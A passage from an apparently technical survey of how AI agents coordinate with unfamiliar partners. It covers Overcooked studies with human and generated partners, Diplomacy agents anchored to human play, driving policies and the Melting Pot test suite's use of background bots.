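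In the lever game, separate runs have no shared reason to prefer any of the nine equal levers, so they choose differently and cross-play reveals the mismatch. In the handover, every run has the same reason to start immediately, so cross-play can miss this shared habit. Training also included up to eight earlier versions of the giver to add variety, but these had the same timing. The rank signals of other-play agents are an earlier example of a shared habit. Testing with human partners can reveal some of these habits. In the 2020 tests by Hu and colleagues, a Hanabi agent that scored 20.99 with agents from other seeds averaged 9.15 with people.

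A simple change to training repairs the robot's failure. In each training episode, the giver's hand stays still for a random time of up to one second, and the receiver gets no signal of how long. After 300 further updates, success with the scripted givers rose to 80.5% and 80.0%. Receivers that trained for just as long without the delay reached only 35.0% and 41.0%, so the extra training doesn't explain the gain. Performance with a partner that starts promptly didn't get worse. The repair also works if the giver stops learning, which suggests that the receiver only needs to train with partners whose start time it can't predict.

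The improved scores show that a receiver can succeed with these scripted givers about 80% of the time. The givers therefore weren't simply too difficult, and at least 50 percentage points of the first receivers' shortfall was regret.

These results support only limited conclusions, because the experiments used a simulator that supplied exact positions, no human giver and only two training seeds. The training delays of 0 to 1 second also overlap with the scripted givers' starting times of 0.2 to 1.2 seconds, so the main test isn't far outside what the receiver had practised. With givers that started later than any training delay, the repaired receivers succeeded in 77.0% and 55.5% of cases, against 23.5% and 11.0% before the repair. This is a large improvement, but the two seeds differ widely. Training from scratch with random delays gave success rates of 81.0% for one seed and 49.0% for the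 other.

The researchers had to identify the shared habit before they could break it, and their fix addresses only that habit. One scripted giver lets go only when the receiver holds still, and withdraws permanently if the parcel moves more than 3 centimetres too early. Every receiver they trained, including one that had practised holding still, succeeded with this giver less than 5% of the time.

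## Human partners in the cooking game Overcooked

Scripted givers and agents from other seeds stand in for people, the partners who matter most in practice. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that has become the usual test with human partners.

Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. To deliver a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step a cook can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of it. Both players see the whole kitchen, so unlike in Hanabi, they have no hidden cards to signal about. The hard part is dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way.

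The 2019 study used five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they block each other unless both go round in the same direction. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a separate room, one with the onions close to the pots and the other with the serving counter close to the pots. Forced Coordination also separates the cooks, but one can reach only the ingredients and dishes while the other does the cooking and serving, so neither can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, a cook can do everything alone by walking around a long counter, but a pair works faster by passing onions across it.

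### Training with a copy or with an imitation of a person

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen after discarding very poor ones. They trained a separate model of human play on each half of these games using behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person would do in a given situation. One model served as a training partner, while the other, the proxy human, appeared only in tests.

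Carroll and colleagues then compared three main kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of three learning agents, and one trained with the human model. The last kind usually had to start in self-play, because when it trained with a competent human model from the outset, it tended to let the model do the cooking. They also trained an agent directly with the proxy human, which they called the gold standard. This agent approximates the best response to that partner, so its score can be used to separate regret from the raw gap.

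The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but far worse with the proxy human. With that partner, they struggled to match even the simple imitation of a person. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the proxy human is a weaker cook, and even the gold standard earned less with it than self-play agents earn together. But the self-play agents also fell well short of the gold standard, and this shortfall is their regret. Agents trained with the human model came much closer to the gold standard.

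The same ordering appeared with 60 real participants, though less strongly. Each participant played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01).

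Before this analysis, Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, mostly ones in which people made no real attempt to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense for measuring how well an agent helps someone who wants to make soup, but less so for studying robustness, because people who test an agent's limits are among the unfamiliar partners it will meet.

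### How a good cook gets stuck

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot. People use both. If a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to deal with the soup in the top one, and did nothing useful in the meantime. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually expected traffic to go one way for each part of the job. When a person came the other way, the agent walked into them and kept doing so until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used either pot as needed. It insisted on the shorter route when carrying a dish to collect soup, but when carrying onions it tended to follow whichever direction the person had chosen. (These descriptions come from watching games, and Carroll and colleagues label them as speculation.)

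Assuming the other player is perfect does little harm in a competitive game, which may be why self-play had looked so dependable. Suppose an agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3 points. An opponent's mistake can only raise that score, to 7 in one of the paper's examples. Suppose instead that the players share the reward, and the agent chooses a branch where they would earn 8 if its partner played perfectly. If the partner makes a mistake there, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

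The human model may have helped because it resembles people, or merely because its erratic play leads the agent into situations that a polished self-play pair never reaches. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely. They pointed out that population training should also have produced variety, yet those agents failed in much the same way. This is weak evidence, because a population of three may contain very little variety. Better evidence comes from their planning program, which computes a near-optimal joint plan afresh from any situation and so doesn't depend on having met that situation before. It still did much worse with the proxy human than with itself, largely because its plans assumed a partner who moved without delay. However, the planner was fast enough to test in only two kitchens.

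### Partners with more conventions and less skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced fictitious co-play, a method that uses no recordings of people. It first trains 32 agents separately by self-play. These agents differ only in their random seeds, which is enough for them to settle on different conventions. The method saves three snapshots of each agent: untrained, at half its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then learns to do as well as possible with all 96 snapshots. Because the snapshots no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adapting.

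The table gives the mean number of soups delivered per episode with three groups of test partners. The versions without snapshots train only with fully trained agents.

| Test partner | Seeds and snapshots | Seeds only | Seeds and four network designs, no snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

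The snapshots accounted for most of the improvement, and the number of seeds mattered less. When paired with the model of human play, agents trained with snapshots of only four partners delivered 8.4 soups, while agents trained with 32 finished partners delivered 4.7. With snapshots included, going from 32 partners to 128 raised the figure only from 10.6 to 10.8. If clashing conventions had been the main obstacle, 32 finished partners should have helped far more than snapshots of four. The agents seem to have most needed practice with partners who were slow or did nothing. People in the later trial spent much of their time standing still, which a partner trained by self-play hardly ever does.

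In that trial, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with agents of every type. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent, though only narrowly over the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used both about as evenly as people did (its usage of the two differed by 11 percentage points and theirs by 14), while the other agents strongly favoured one.

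All 32 partners had trained on the game's own reward, so none had preferences of its own. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows the consequence in a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. When a person who dislikes onions puts tomatoes in the pot, the fictitious co-play agent keeps adding onions, and the mixed soup is worthless. The paper concludes that the training partners must include some with human preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

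*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduces CoMeDi, a method that trains each new partner to score badly with the existing ones, so that it learns an incompatible way to play. The method also includes a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage the game. In a trial with 25 people in Coordination Ring, only CoMeDi scored higher than an expert human partner did (p = 0.045). But just 2,349 of the 5,000 situations it encountered with people clearly belonged to any one of its trained conventions.

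### Generating new partners

Any finite set of training partners leaves out some styles of play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) try to fill these gaps with a model that can produce new partners. The model's encoder compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, *z*, which captures the player's style. Its decoder predicts the player's next action from *z* and the game so far. Training also keeps the distribution of *z* close to a standard bell curve, so that a random draw from that curve should give a plausible player.

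At the start of each training episode, the program draws a new *z* and the decoder plays as that partner, μ_z. The cooperating agent's policy π maximises

E[ V(π, μ_z) ]

where V is the pair's expected reward and the average is over draws of *z*. If a few recordings of people are available, the program can encode them, take the mean of the resulting values and draw new partners around that mean. It then spends less of the training on styles that no person uses.

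Liang and colleagues tested nine kinds of agent with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-Strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient ruins the pot. In the harder kitchen, agents trained directly with the best simulated population scored 64, while agents trained with partners that a generator produced from that population scored 88. Because both sets of partners came from the same source, the generator must account for the difference. The version that also used human recordings beat the strongest earlier methods by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen. Participants rated the agents trained with generated partners as more adaptive and less frustrating.

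The same trial complicates the case against human data, because training with a simple imitation of people was the best of the older methods on the Multi-Strategy Counter layout. Fictitious co-play had beaten that method in 2021. The reason may be that as the number of workable strategies grows, a population trained only on reward is less likely to include what people do. The generator also can't make up for an important strategy missing from the population. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, because its safeguard discourages pairs that spoil each other's soup, as onion cooks and tomato cooks do. Agents trained with partners generated from that population never learned to use them either.

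Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, a preprint from October 2026, start from descriptions in words. They observe that two cooks may take different paths while both do nothing but carry onions, so a method that rewards varied movement can produce a population with a single strategy. PopGen asks a language model for many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who specialises in filling pots, then asks it to keep the best. It measures the variety of a set of *K* descriptions by turning each into a vector *e* of length 1 and averaging the distance

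√(2(1 − *e*ₖ · *e*ₗ))

over all pairs. A language model next writes each description as a Python program that plays the game. A second model watches the program play and judges whether it fits its description, and a third suggests corrections, until the fit is good enough or the attempts run out. The cooperating agent trains with these fixed programs and meets the ones it does badly with more often.

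Varied descriptions don't guarantee varied play. The judge accepted an average of 66% of trial games as matching their description across four environments, and 63% in Overcooked. When the language model instead wrote a reward function and a network learned from it, the average was only 43%, which supports the decision to write programs. But because the judge rejected about a third of the games, the distance between descriptions is only a rough guide to how differently the partners play.

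### One partner in very many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues (2019) suggested that training one agent by self-play on arbitrary kitchens might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their generator takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, scatters pots, onions, dishes and serving counters along them, sometimes rotates the result, and checks that the cooks can reach what they need. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agent, which has a memory of the episode so far, plays only with itself, in a new kitchen each episode.

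Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small grid game. Two agents start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different goal squares. In the fixed version, each self-play run settles on who goes up and who goes down, so unfamiliar partners often clash. Agents trained with shifting starts and goals had never seen the fixed version, yet they scored 0.931 there with unfamiliar partners, where an ideal partner would score 0.955. When a second pair of goals was added, making four ways to succeed, their score fell to 0.404. Fictitious co-play did worse, at 0.251, but training on varied layouts was still far from solving the problem once there were more conventions to choose from.

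In Overcooked, every method used 3 billion training steps. Agents trained in many generated kitchens were then tested in the five original kitchens, which had been left out of their training, with partners from other training seeds. They averaged about 130 points, more than agents trained in those five kitchens by self-play or with varied partners. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained with fictitious co-play or E3T scored zero. E3T is a form of self-play that mixes random actions into the partner's behaviour and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do.

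The results of the human trial were more mixed. Eighty people played in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with them than fictitious co-play agents did (p < 0.001), despite never having seen either kitchen. E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen, scored higher still. But participants rated the agents trained in many kitchens best across seven questions about the quality of cooperation, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents get out of people's way and go along with what people are doing, which lowers the score when a person's plan is poor.

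### Varied partners or varied kitchens

Strouse and colleagues varied only the training partners and kept the learning algorithm and the network the same. Their results show that more varied partners improve play with people, at least in kitchens the agent knows. They didn't test new kitchens. Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens and kept to a single partner. They gave every method the same number of steps and used the same network for fictitious co-play as for their own method. Their results show that varied kitchens alone can improve play with strangers.

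Their comparison is less informative about whether training in varied kitchens is better than training with varied partners. The fictitious co-play agents that scored zero in new kitchens had each trained in a single kitchen, so their scores show the effect of that restriction and little about the effect of their partners. Strouse and colleagues had trained one agent for all five kitchens, with a view centred on the agent, which may generalise better. The new kitchens also have the same walls as the training kitchens, so the test favours agents trained on kitchens from the same generator.

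Varying both partners and kitchens would settle the question. Jha and colleagues tried this by combining their generator with E3T, and the average in the original five kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. But those agents had reached only half the training reward of the others after the same number of steps, so they may have needed more training. In the smaller goal-meeting task of Zhang and colleagues, the combination clearly beat varying places alone. Given the present evidence, it's reasonable to expect that both help and that combining them takes more training than either alone.

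*OvercookedV2* (2025) suggests why two such different treatments work. It exposes agents in self-play training to the sort of situations unfamiliar partners might create, without adding any partners. Agents trained separately in this way coordinated well in the original game. The paper concludes that most of the failure came from situations self-play never reaches, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination. Its new version adds hidden information and chance events, so that coordinating requires more than recognising the situation.

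This fits the rest of the evidence fairly well. An agent that has only seen soup in the top pot doesn't need to guess its partner's convention, because it can see the onions in the bottom pot. It only needs to have practised with them there, and training with half-trained partners or in unfamiliar kitchens provides that practice. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent can't learn from practice which lever a stranger will pull. But lack of practice doesn't explain every failure in Overcooked. The 2019 planner could handle any situation and still did badly because it misjudged how its partner would move. The agent that put onions in tomato soup had no reason to think that anyone would prefer a soup the reward didn't favour.

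### What a score can hide

Testing with a human model is convenient but may favour agents that trained with a similar model. Liang and colleagues therefore left such agents out of their simulated comparison and judged them only with real people. Tests with real people have a different problem, because people adapt to the agent. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even with somebody in the way, and people learned to keep out of that corner. The team's score then includes the person's effort to work around the agent, so it understates how bad the agent is.

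Participants' ratings can show differences that scores miss. In the trial by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered about as many soups with agents trained in a learning population as with agents trained with a human model, but they preferred the agents trained with a human model (p = 0.003). Ratings shouldn't replace scores, though. The agents that Jha and colleagues' participants liked best delivered less soup than E3T, and whether they are better partners depends on how much deliveries matter compared with people's preferences.

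Averages can also hide failures in situations that rarely come up. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit tests from software engineering. The tester sets up an unusual situation and checks whether the agent does something sensible. For example, the tester might put the agent beside a finished soup with a partner who never moves, and see whether the agent fetches a dish. Such a test can expose a fault that barely affects the average score, but only if the tester thinks of the situation.

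The choice of test partners matters just as much. *ZSC-Eval* trains candidate partners with extra rewards for particular behaviours, then selects a set whose best responses differ as much as possible. It compares best responses because partners can behave differently and still require the same thing from the agent. For example, two cooks who carry onions by different routes both need someone to serve the soup, so testing with both adds little. The Best Response Proximity score then adjusts for each partner's cooking skill.

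Teiletche and colleagues report each agent's reward with its worst test partner and which jobs the agent does. The test partners are scripts with fixed habits, written without a language model. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the shares of the agent's completed subtasks that were loading onions and scooping finished soup. The last column gives the mean reward with the worst partner over five runs, with its standard deviation. MEP is a method that rewards a population for varied behaviour.

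| Training partners | Loading onions | Scooping soup | Worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen programs | 26% | 27% | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| Finished self-play agents | 0% | 56% | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0% | 62% | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MEP | 9% | 52% | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| CoMeDi | 68% | 6% | 11.2 ± 0.5 |

The shares explain the zeros, because the self-play partners mostly fetched onions and an agent trained with them never had to learn that job. With a partner who doesn't fetch onions either, no soup gets made. Half-trained snapshots didn't help, since they also mostly carried onions, just less well. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to how varied its partners were in a given experiment. Fictitious co-play, for example, did well with people in 2021, but its partner population in this experiment was useless.

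PopGen's lead with the worst partner is less certain than its average suggests. Rewards in this game can't be negative, so with a mean of 31.2 and a standard deviation of 44.6, at most two of the five runs can have reached the mean. Some may have done no better than CoMeDi, which scored about 11 every time. In a separate experiment, Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct programs in a training pool of eight. With one or two distinct programs, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case reward rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. They haven't yet tested any of these agents with people.

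## Self-play agents among human-like players in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players. Unlike the cooks in Overcooked, who share a goal, only one player can win outright, but players rarely get far without help from a rival. The board is a map of Europe with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Players who hold more centres can build more armies and fleets, and a player who controls 18 wins outright and scores 1, while everyone else scores 0. In a draw, a common rule gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores always add up to 1, so equally strong players average one seventh, or 14.3%.

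On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally needs support. Players may support each other's units, but the support works only if it exactly matches the other unit's order.

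Players usually negotiate all this between turns, but the no-press version forbids messages. A player who wants to help a neighbour must guess what the neighbour will order, write the matching support, and trust the neighbour not to betray them afterwards. Orders are also the only way to propose an alliance, for instance by supporting a unit that did not need it. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out that dealings between any two players are therefore far from zero-sum, even though the whole game is.

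### When self-play comes with a guarantee

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who cannot gain by changing strategy also cannot reduce the first player's average payoff below its equilibrium value. In a balanced game that value is a draw, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to anyone.

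It also doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. If the two players' strategies come from different equilibria, each player still has its guarantee, and the result is still *v*. Self-play methods that provably approach an equilibrium therefore prepare an agent to play against both strangers and copies of itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a recent success of this kind in a two-player online strategy game, where an agent trained without human data held the top of the public ranking over a two-month trial.

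The argument fails with three players. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cleo each name one of the others. Two players who name each other split a prize of 1, and the other player gets nothing. If no two name each other, each player gets 1/3. Anna and Ben naming each other is an equilibrium, and so is Ben and Cleo naming each other. If Anna follows the first equilibrium while Ben and Cleo follow the second, she names Ben, he names Cleo, and she gets 0 instead of 1/2. Anna has made no mistake that self-play could have corrected, and the game is as zero-sum as poker because the prize is fixed.

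*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* proves a limit on how much a self-play strategy can lose against new opponents in some multiplayer games. The limit holds if the game is close to a collection of separate two-player contests and those contests meet a stability condition. The paper finds that a small version of poker fits this description in the part of the game that self-play strategies reach. Diplomacy is much less likely to fit it because players form alliances.

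### The same method with one opponent and with six

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, with no human games. For each position, one neural network proposes orders for every player, and another estimates how well each player will do in the positions that could follow. The program looks for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, treating the estimates as final scores, as if the game ended after that turn. It usually plays that equilibrium but occasionally picks from the proposals at random, and it trains both networks on the results of the search. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so the proposals could easily miss a good one. To find better combinations, the program also changes the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time and keeps variants that do better.

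The first test of DORA used a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, practiced against DORA as much as they wanted and then played 26 games against it. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for lucky choices.

Even here, the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second agent solely to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of games, or 85.8% when DORA searched for extra moves during play. The human experts had found no such weakness despite their practice.

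In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA played against agents built on human games. One was DipNet, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained to imitate play in a collection of more than 150,000 human games (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). Another, SearchBot, starts from a policy that imitates people and improves on it by looking one turn ahead. The last agent in the table started from networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play. Each row gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another.

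| Agent seated alone | With six DipNets | With six SearchBots | With six DORAs | With six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | 14.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 14.3% | 2.2% |
| Human-started self-play | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

The 14.3% entries can be calculated without an experiment, because seven copies of any agent each average one seventh of the score. Training return is even less informative here than in the cooperative games, because seven beginners would average the same score per player as seven experts.

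One DORA scores 11.0% among six SearchBots, and one SearchBot scores 1.1% among six DORAs. Both scores are below 14.3%, the one-seventh share expected if all players were equally skilled, so a difference in skill alone can't explain them. The most likely explanation is that each population has its own conventions. For example, two players who both want to attack a third must still settle which of them moves and which supports. Two DORAs from different training runs also clashed. The first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first. A difference in skill can't explain these scores either, since both are below one seventh and the same procedure produced both agents.

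The raw gap between the baseline and DORA's score greatly understates how far DORA falls short. Against six SearchBots, DORA scored 11.0%, only 3.3 percentage points below the 14.3% baseline. But the human-started agent scored 36.3% against the same opponents, so DORA's regret is at least 25.3 points. Against six DipNets, DORA scored 22.8%, which is 8.5 points above the baseline, but SearchBot scored 49.4%, so DORA's regret is at least 26.6 points.

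The human-started agent did so well partly because Bakhtin and colleagues restricted its training. Throughout self-play, it considered only orders proposed by a fixed model that imitated people, and the researchers stopped training early. Among six SearchBots, the agent scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. A version whose proposal model could change during training scored 18.6% after 300,000 updates. Starting from human play evidently isn't enough, because further self-play gradually leads the agent away from it.

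### A penalty for straying from human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced these makeshift restrictions with an explicit penalty. They first trained a network to imitate players in about 46,000 online games, using only moves by the better-rated half. Call this imitation the anchor, τ. During self-play, each player chooses a policy π to maximise

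U(π) = *u*(π) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where *u*(π) is the player's expected score given what the others do, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) · log( π(*a*) / τ(*a*) )

with the sum running over the possible actions *a*. The penalty is zero if the player copies the anchor exactly, and large if the player often chooses something people hardly ever do. Once the search has settled, the probability of an action is proportional to

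τ(*a*) · exp( Q(*a*) / λ )

where Q(*a*) is the expected score from that action.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%. If both orders are worth the same, the agent keeps the 90–10 split whatever λ is. If B is worth 0.1 more, on a scale where a win is 1, the agent plays B about 23% of the time with λ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.01. So with a weak penalty, the agent departs from human habits when it gains by doing so, but keeps to them when the options are equally good. In those cases, self-play alone could settle on any of them.

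*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (2026) studies this use of an anchor in small two-player zero-sum games that have many equilibria. Changing the anchor changed which equilibrium training reached, but those equilibria all had the same value against a best-responding opponent, to within 0.0001. The choice of anchor therefore matters in such games only against opponents who play imperfectly, but in seven-player Diplomacy it can matter even when everyone else is playing an equilibrium perfectly.

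The 2022 method also allows for differences between people. During planning, it draws each player's λ at random from a set of values, so some simulated players follow the anchor closely and others mostly pursue their score. The agent itself then plays with a low λ, which means it plans for human-like play from the others but follows the anchor only loosely in its own moves. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, named for the lower of the two λ values used to train each one.

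The agents played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and each of the four agents played 50 games. BRBot, third in the table, learned a best response to the human-imitation policy itself, much as some Overcooked agents trained with a model of human play. The ranks come from a rating that corrects for the strength of the opponents and the player's starting country, and cover the 43 players, human or artificial, with at least five games.

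| Agent | Average score with six people | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. DORA's score is close to one seventh, so it did about as well as an average participant. That is a poor result for a method that had beaten the leading players in games with only one opponent. Measured against Diplodocus-High's score, DORA's regret is roughly 14 points. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, and on its own it doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot.

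Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, though they disagreed about which, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". The experts said DORA attacked too many neighbours at once and didn't anticipate that those neighbours would turn against it. As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. One expert attributed this to a failure to account for vindictiveness, which a population of score-maximisers would have little reason to show.

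### The price of an anchor

The method needs records of people playing, which don't exist for a new game or a new kind of task. It also prepares the agent for the people in those records. Bakhtin and colleagues got their training games from webdiplomacy.net and recruited tournament players from the same site and from Diplomacy mailing lists, so the test didn't include a community with different habits. The 2021 results suggest that an agent could do poorly in such a community, because the human-started agent, which did very well with human-like players, scored 3.2% among six DORAs.

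A low λ ties the agent fairly loosely to human play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way*, recalls that Diplodocus often found strategies experienced players avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets. But finding unusual strategies is a different skill from adjusting to the other players in a particular game. One of the tournament's experts noticed that when a neighbour declined an alliance, Diplodocus-High often kept proposing the same one.

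Later work in Diplomacy has made the approach more efficient without testing it with new kinds of players. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to choose orders one unit at a time, using targets from a search anchored to DipNet. They report that it beats Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with messages, with 1.5% as much training data, though they estimated the amount used for Cicero from its use of computer chips. All the opponents were programs, so the result provides little evidence about play with people.

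*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses anchored reinforcement learning to build stand-ins for human partners in Hanabi. Imitation alone produced poor stand-ins, since three copies of an imitating agent scored zero in 70.92% of their games. Further training with a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy reduced this to 0.27%. These figures measure how well an agent plays with copies of itself, which could improve even as its play becomes less human-like.

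In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) study how much human data an anchor needs in simulated driving. In training, one policy controls every car and earns 1 when a car reaches its destination and minus 1 when a car collides or leaves the road. The penalty for diverging from the human model is measured in the other direction, D(τ ‖ π), so it is large when the policy rarely does something the human model often does. In the main test, the policy drives one car while all other road users repeat recorded movements.

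With 30 minutes of human driving as the anchor, the policy's at-fault collision rate fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. Without an anchor, its total collision rate, regardless of fault, was 1.0% among copies of itself and 2.7% in recorded traffic, though some of that rise comes from recorded cars hitting it from behind. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play driving in a similar way and adds a reward for actions that the human model considers likely.

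The improvement is narrower than the collision figure suggests. In the test with recorded traffic, cars with the 30-minute anchor left the road in 1.4% of drives, compared with 0.6% without it. Adding the rate of all collisions, regardless of fault, brings the totals to 3.4% with the anchor and 3.3% without it. With 30 hours of data the total is 2.5%, so more data does help by this measure. The recorded drivers also can't react, so the test measures how well the cars fit in with human traffic rather than mutual adjustment between drivers.

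A policy anchored to recordings of one city's drivers might need new recordings for another city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tries to avoid this by adapting policies from Boston to Singapore, and from Singapore to Boston, without recordings of people driving in the new city. Policies from five training seeds succeeded about as often with one another as with copies of themselves. They could still all share a habit that local drivers don't have, as the handover robots could.

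## Melting Pot: testing trained agents among unfamiliar players

The Diplomacy tests used a single game and whichever opponents were available. Leibo and colleagues wanted a test for many games and any training method. Building a new test world takes about as much work as building a new computer game, but in a multi-agent game researchers can make a new test just by changing the players. Melting Pot, the suite Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, creates tests this way for games ranging from pure competition to pure common interest, most with about eight players. It was the basis of a contest in 2023.

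Leibo and colleagues illustrate the aim with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or, if they sell well, the majority. Its cars have to cope in both cases, among human drivers and other companies' cars.

### Substrates, scenarios and the score

A substrate is the physical game, including its map, objects and rules. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population of held-out agents, which fill some of the player slots.

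Researchers may train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They can give the learning algorithm the other players' observations and rewards during training, but the agents won't have this information in the test. Scenarios are for testing only, and the agents don't learn during the test.

The score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the agents under test. Number the seats in the game from 1 to *N*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if a focal agent has seat *i* and 0 if a background agent has it. With *m* focal seats,

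score = (1/*m*) · Σ *c*ᵢ · E[*R*ᵢ]

where *R*ᵢ is the return earned in seat *i*, and the expectation covers the random choice of policies for all the seats. This is R(*f* with *g*), the quantity that the gap subtracts from the training return. Suppose four focal agents earn 10, 20, 30 and 40 in a seven-player game. Their score is 25, whatever the other three players earn.

In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and the scenario tests whether the cooperation a population has built up survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, background agents outnumber focal agents, and the scenario often tests whether a newcomer can recognise and follow the local convention. Some scenarios have equal numbers of both. A further test, called universalization, fills every seat with copies of one focal policy.

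### How to make a stranger

Leibo and colleagues call the background agents bots and train them by reinforcement learning too. The designer chooses a special reward for each bot to produce a particular behavior. The game software registers events such as a player eating an apple or cleaning a river, so the designer can reward a bot directly for cleaning. This makes the bot's task much easier than the focal agents' task, because the focal agents get only an image of their surroundings and the game's real reward.

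When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, the designer trains a network to pursue several simple goals on command and writes a short program that switches between them. One bot made this way cleans the river only while other players are cleaning it.

Designers can also make bots that appear to have a skill no algorithm could yet learn. In Commons Harvest: Partnership, players gather apples in rooms with two entrances, so two players must each guard an entrance and trust the other not to take all the apples. To create trustworthy partners, the designers penalized bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The bots learned not to cross it, so each guarded its own entrance and ate only from its own side.

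Before using a bot, the designers watch it play 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, and they reject it if it doesn't do what they rewarded it for. But the bots are learned policies too, so one that behaves as planned among other bots may behave differently among focal agents. Leibo and colleagues try to prevent this by training the bots alongside some that are likely to resemble future focal agents. Even so, a surprising score may partly reflect a bot that isn't behaving as intended.

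### The 2021 experiment

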